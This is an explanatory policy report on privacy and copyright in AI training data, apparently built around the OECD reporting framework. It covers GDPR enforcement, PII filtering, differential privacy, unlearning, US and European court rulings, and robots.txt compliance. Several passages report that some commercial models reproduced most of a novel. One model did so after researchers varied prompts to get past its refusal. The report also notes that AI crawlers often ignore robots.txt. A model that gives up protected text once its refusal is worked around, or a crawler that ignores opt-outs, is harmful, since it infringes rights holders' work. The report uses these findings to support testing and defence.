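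According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, several global technology companies had planned to train on data that AI agents extracted from private messaging services. They dropped the plans after the regulator objected that this would breach the GDPR. Such messages also contain data about people who never agreed to let an agent read them. The regulator obtained these commitments without a fine. This fits the approach it describes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which includes voluntary talks with companies before they launch products.

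The European Commission proposed changing the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, but would keep the balancing test and add an unconditional right to object. It would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a dataset despite efforts to keep it out. Parliament and the member states have to agree before any of this becomes law, and ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open in June 2026, so developers should plan around the existing legitimate interests test.

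The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission is instead using its power over unfair or deceptive practices to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). It asked for documents about the companies' policies on privacy, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). Such an inquiry would naturally examine whether a company kept its promises to users. That gives little protection to people who appear in scraped data and were never promised anything.

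### Keeping personal data out of the training set

The simplest protection is to exclude sources that consist mostly of personal data, such as people-search directories, CV sites and patient forums, so that the developer doesn't have to find and remove that data later. But personal data also appears on ordinary pages, which a list of excluded sites will miss.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), by Rachel Hong and colleagues, audited about 0.1% of DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion web images with captions. The researchers found thousands of identity documents, including passports and payment cards, and more than 800 job application documents that they could match to real people. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed about 102 million. The makers had not filtered the text for email addresses or social security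 numbers, so the audit is better evidence about lightly cleaned datasets than about the best available cleaning.

Software for removing identifiers usually combines fixed patterns, which work well for email addresses and card numbers, with models that recognise names and addresses from context. In a dataset with one billion identifiers, a detector that finds 99% of them still leaves ten million, and one that finds 99.9% leaves one million. A stricter detector also removes more harmless text, such as the names of historical figures, which can make a model trained on the data worse at answering questions about those figures.

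The 99% figure also depends on what counts as an identifier. A passage about "the only dentist on the island" contains no name or number, but neighbours would know who the dentist was. Developers need to measure detection separately for each language and type of data, because a high average can hide poor results for names from less common languages.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the trained model, and it doesn't depend on finding identifiers. In the usual method, the developer calculates how each record would adjust the model's parameters, caps the size of each adjustment, and adds random noise to the total.

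Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, a training method M, and any set of possible outcomes S. The guarantee is:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. With ε = 2, the record can multiply the probability by at most exp(2), or about 7.4, before δ is added. If a model trained without someone's record had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain phone number, adding the record could raise that to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ.

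The guarantee covers one record, which is not necessarily one person. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with ε = 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a phone number appears in three sequences, the limit for all three together is exp(6), or about 403, which is a far weaker guarantee. To protect everything about one person, the developer would need to know which passages concern that person, and scraped text is rarely labelled that way.

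Google tested VaultGemma by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no detectable memorisation. But VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On ARC-Challenge, a set of mostly four-option science questions, VaultGemma scored 26.5%, barely better than guessing, compared with 38.3% for Gemma 3. Google judged VaultGemma roughly as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer design, which may explain some of the gap between the two models.

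That is a major drawback for a general-purpose model. Differential privacy is easier to justify when a developer fine-tunes an existing model on a small, sensitive dataset, such as customer messages. The developer then usually knows which records belong to which customer and can protect each customer's data as a whole.

### Testing for leaks and filtering outputs

Developers that don't use differential privacy have to rely more on testing. In an extraction test like Google's, they prompt the model with the start of a training passage and see whether it continues with the original text. They can also plant invented records in the training data, repeat some more often than others, and later check which ones the model reproduces. This shows how many repetitions it takes before a record leaks, without risking anyone's real data.

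A membership inference test measures whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. Revealing this can be harmful even if the model never outputs the record, for example when the dataset consists of one clinic's patients. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested models of 10 million to one billion parameters. They trained many reference models on different samples of web text to compare how a model behaves on records that were in its training data and on records that weren't. The attack did better than chance, but in realistic settings it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

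This is mildly reassuring for ordinary web text. But the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and an average reveals little about people with unusual or repeated records. Developers should report results for the most exposed records as well as the average.

Output filters, which check a model's answers before users see them, can catch some of the leaks that remain. They work best on fixed formats such as card numbers. Names are harder to filter because different people can have the same name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when generating the name "David Mayer", and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter also leaves the data inside the model, so it offers no protection if the developer releases the model's parameters for others to run.

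### Handling deletion requests

Deleting someone's record from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. During training, each batch of text slightly adjusts many of the model's parameters, and later adjustments build on earlier ones. The record's effect ends up spread across parameters that also encode what the model learned from other text, so the developer can't delete it as a separate entry.

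The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the record, but doing this for every request is far too expensive. Developers can instead collect requests and apply them to the next model, but the old one may stay in use for months or years. Another approach, called unlearning, adjusts the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data.

Unlearning can hide information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), using news articles and books. Models adjusted with methods designed to preserve their general abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the models' parameters at lower precision, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. A developer that relies on unlearning should repeat its leakage tests on every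 version it releases.

Retraining a model after removing some people's details can also cause it to memorise other people's, as Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025). A developer that honours a deletion request can't assume that everyone else's data is as safe as before. Adding personal details increased memorisation of other people's details by up to about 7.5 times in the experiments.

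A developer that receives a deletion request should remove the record from its stored datasets, block the source from future collection and test whether current models reproduce the information. If they do, it can add a filter while it prepares a new model. It should also tell the person which of these steps it has taken, because "we have deleted your data" is misleading if a deployed model can still produce it.

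### What companies report about privacy

Version 1 of the reporting framework asked organisations how they protect privacy and stop their systems from "divulging confidential or sensitive data" (question 2f), and whether they disclose privacy policies covering personal data, user prompts and outputs (question 3c). Bogen and colleagues found that most first-round answers gave little detail.

Question 10 of version 2.0 has tick-boxes for publishing information about privacy practices, using security controls such as encryption, giving business customers privacy settings, and applying privacy-enhancing technologies. The OECD puts differential privacy in one box with synthetic data and two other techniques, so a company that trained its main model with differential privacy and one that generated some artificial test records could both tick it. Question 17 asks whether the organisation publishes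 privacy policies, and 17A asks for links to them.

None of these tick-boxes covers the legal ground for training, which was central to both the Italian and German cases. They also leave out excluded sources, leakage tests and deletion requests. A company can choose to supply all of this in Question 10A, where it describes its main privacy measures in its own words. In its 2023 reply to the Garante, OpenAI named its types of source, the sites it excluded, the software it used to remove personal details and its legal ground. A company could give the same information in one paragraph in 10A, and add the results of its leakage tests.

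## Respecting copyright and other intellectual property in training data

Which copyright law an organisation should follow under principle eleven depends on where the developer copies a work. These were the main rules across the G7 on training on copyrighted works without permission in December 2026.

| | Rule | Can a rights holder refuse? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use: a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market | The statute has no opt-out | The result depends on the facts of each case |
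| EU (including France, Germany and Italy) | The text and data mining exception allows copying for automated analysis, even for profit | Yes, by reserving rights, in machine-readable form for online content | The developer must have lawful access to the work |
| Japan | Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis and other uses that don't aim at enjoying the work | The statute has no opt-out | The copying must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests |
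| United Kingdom | An exception covers text and data analysis for non-commercial research | Commercial developers need permission anyway | Commercial training falls outside the exception |

Suppose a developer buys an e-book whose publisher has reserved its rights, and copies it to train a commercial model. Japan would probably allow this, while in the EU and the UK the developer would need a licence. An American court would have to weigh the four fair use factors. In December 2024 the UK government proposed an exception that rights holders could opt out of, but ministers backed away from it after musicians and writers objected.

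A company that moves its training to Japan may still have to respect European copyright opt-outs if it sells in Europe. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says providers should respect these opt-outs wherever they train, although a preamble doesn't create duties by itself.

### Fair use in the American courts

Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books, and downloaded more than seven million digital copies from pirate sites. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that training on books was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books themselves. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users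 copies of their books, so Alsup didn't decide how that would have affected the case.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. It had faced possible damages of more than $1 trillion at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026) covers listed books that Anthropic downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. The list has 482,460 works, and rights holders claimed 440,490 of them, according to court filings cited in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Before lawyers' fees and costs, the fund comes to $3,109 for each listed work, or about $3,405 for each claimed work, because unclaimed shares stay in the fund. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final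 Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued Meta over pirated books used to train its Llama models. Meta won, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence. Chhabria thought that training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with competing works and reduce sales of the originals, a harm lawyers call market dilution. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because a model lets one person produce far more text than any class of pupils could. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with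 others while downloading them.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the rights holder. As Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the start-up ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, and took many of the memos' questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. ROSS advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that copying them was not fair use.

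ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the court's reply that ROSS and Westlaw both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, and the court did not accept convenience as a reason for copying the headnotes instead. ROSS also didn't contest that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, which should worry any developer that buys its data from others.

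ROSS's system generated no text of its own. The ruling binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which doesn't include California or New York. A chatbot maker can still argue that it uses novels for a different purpose than readers do, but a developer that trains on a competitor's product to replace it now has a much weaker case.

The next important ruling may come from New York, where *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over 10.8 million works. As of 2 November, the judge had not yet ruled on fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has told the court that training on protected text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The publishers reply that this position would let technology companies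 freely copy entire articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It considers the training probably fair use, but not the way the chatbot fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers.

### Whether a model contains copies

European courts have disagreed about whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it learned from. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs almost word for word. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics and that this was copying. It found that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because storing a whole text goes further than analysing it. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for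 the lyrics in the answers. The judgment was at first instance and open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK. It argued instead that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that the company had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the finished model did not store any of Getty's photographs. Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that carried its watermark, and later got permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

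The two courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics. How much text a model reproduces depends heavily on the work and on how hard someone tries to extract it.

*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, tested four commercial models of 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3%, without the researchers trying to get round either model's safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8% after the researchers tried many altered versions of the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4%.

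Newer models have replaced all four, so these figures don't describe current products. But they are evidence that a model that refuses a plain request for a book's text may still be able to reproduce it.

Most books are much harder to extract. In a 2025 study of open-weight models, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the same Harry Potter novel well enough to complete a 50-token passage correctly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the figure was 0.13%. That fits Chhabria's finding that Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. Because memorisation varies so much between books, a developer's average across thousands of them is weak evidence of how much a model has memorised of the famous ones.

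A chatbot can also copy a work that was never in its training data, by fetching the page when a user asks a question. This is the issue still in dispute in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, says that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November to leave the training questions aside, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on these articles. Judges often follow an advocate general's independent opinion, but they don't have to.

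Szpunar discussed training anyway, though he said some of his views on it were provisional. He thinks training involves copying protected works, but his analysis favours applying the text and data mining exception because he sees no conflict with the normal sale of the works and no unreasonable harm to their owners. He was less favourable to Google on retrieval. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release on the opinion, reports his view that fetching and reusing news articles in real time can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. If the judges agree, a developer with lawful training data could still be liable for articles its chatbot retrieves and reuses.

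### The dispute over consent and payment

Rights holders want developers to ask permission before copying their work. Under an opt-out system, every author and photographer has to keep track of new crawlers (the programs that scrape websites), and can do little about copies on other people's sites. Developers reply that they can't trace the owners of billions of web pages, let alone negotiate with them, and that only the richest companies could afford to try. This argument is good when applied to forum posts and abandoned blogs, but much weaker for books and newspapers, whose publishers are easy to find and already sell licences.

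The argument for payment is that developers profit from work that other people funded and sell products that may compete with it. Developers answer that copyright protects an author's expression but does not prevent new works in the same genre. Rijo notes that several of the briefs OpenAI quotes attack the theory of market dilution. The theory seems stronger for news summaries and stock photographs, which a generated version can easily replace, than for a novel by a writer whom readers already follow. But Chhabria asked for evidence of lost sales, and nobody has yet produced much for most kinds of work.

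Rights holders also count the licence fees they would have earned from training as a loss. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument. It is circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the law requires permission. Rights holders can fairly reply that a market for such licences now exists, and that free copying reduces what developers will pay for them.

### What developers can do, and how it fails

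A developer should first check how it acquired each copy and include this in its record of sources. Anthropic won on the question of whether it could train on books, but still paid $1.5 billion because of where it got some of them. Ready-made datasets are again the main risk. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, circulated for years as part of a popular open dataset called the Pile, so developers who downloaded the Pile got the books too.

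Blocking known pirate sites prevents the most obvious breaches. But these sites often change their addresses, and ordinary websites host copies of the same files, so a list of banned domains is never complete. Searching the collected data for the text of well-known books catches some of what the list misses.

Developers that scrape also have to obey opt-out signals. The most common is robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that particular crawlers should avoid. A crawler can ignore the file. Taein Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt files on their university's websites and watched 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, reported that about 13% of AI bot requests to its customers' sites ignored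 robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit benefits from alarm about scraping, but the university study also found noncompliance. Neither result shows whether a particular developer's training crawler obeys robots.txt.

Even if every crawler obeyed the opt-out signal, gaps would remain. The signal applies to a web address, so it doesn't cover copies of an article posted elsewhere, and it doesn't remove text that a developer scraped before the site added it. A site also has to know a crawler's name to block that crawler without blocking others. *Intellectual Property Issues in Artificial Intelligence Trained on Scraped Data*, an OECD paper of February 2025, suggests a voluntary code of conduct for scraping, standard technical tools and standard contract terms. Standard tools would help most with opt-outs, since a small publisher can't be expected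 to learn a different system for every AI company.

Licensing gives a developer the firmest legal position. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. That is more than the Bartz settlement pays per book, although the settlement compensates for past piracy and does not license future training. But a licence covers only the rights the seller holds. A newspaper may not hold the rights to its agency photographs, and an old publishing contract may not give the publisher the right to license AI training.

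Before release, the developer should test whether the model reproduces protected works, starting with famous ones and any that appear many times in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues' results show that testing with a single plain prompt isn't enough, so the test should include long conversations and attempts to get around refusals. It should look for close matches as well as exact ones.

An output filter can compare answers with an index of protected text and block those that contain long matches. It can miss passages that have been translated or slightly reworded, and a strict setting will also block lawful quotation.

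Rights holders will still find problems that the developer missed, so they need a way to complain to someone who can act on the complaint. As with personal data, the developer can quickly block an output but can't cleanly remove a work from a model it has already trained.

### Copyright in the reporting framework and the EU Code

Version 1 of the OECD's form had one open question on the subject (2e), about how an organisation protects "intellectual property, including copyright-protected content". A company could answer by describing how it protects its own patents and software. Version 2.0 keeps the question as number 9 and adds tick-boxes on training data (9A) and outputs (9B).

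The closest comparison is the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies may sign it to show they meet the AI Act's requirement to have a copyright policy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

| Subject | OECD version 2.0 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
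| Copyright policy | A box for maintaining one | Signatories write one, keep it up to date and apply it |
| Pirate sites | Controls against sources "determined to engage in large-scale piracy" | Crawlers exclude sites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers |
| Technical barriers, such as paywalls | No "unlawful circumvention" | No circumvention of effective barriers |
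| Opt-outs | Respect for preferences "where appropriate/applicable" | Crawlers follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals |
| Infringing outputs | Restrictions and keyword or image filters | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing use in the provider's terms |
| Complaints | A contact point | A contact point and a procedure for handling complaints |

The first five boxes in 9A, on policies, model documentation, piracy, technical barriers and opt-outs, describe acts that an outsider could at least partly verify. For example, a website owner can check server logs to see whether a company's crawler obeyed robots.txt. The box on piracy would be easier to verify if the OECD stated who must determine that a site is a piracy site, as the EU Code does.

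A company that ticks either of two other boxes in 9A endorses a legal argument. The first box covers cleaning or tokenising data "as part of a transformative data preparation process". Every developer of a language model has to split its text into tokens, but courts decide whether copying is transformative under American fair use law. ROSS lost on that question even though it had converted its memos into machine-readable form. The second box covers training that makes "a non-consumptive use" of the data, a phrase lawyers use for computer analysis in which nobody reads the work. That description is hard to reconcile with a model that can recite most of a novel. Neither box has an equivalent in the EU Code, and a tick in either deserves no credit.

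Another box covers consulting or retaining a lawyer to "protect, enforce, and comply with" intellectual property rights. A company that hires lawyers only to defend its own patents could reasonably tick it.

Neither 9A nor 9B has a box for licensing works or for testing whether a model has memorised them, so a developer that has done either has to report it under "Other". The form therefore makes it easier to report a contested legal theory than to report having paid for the data.
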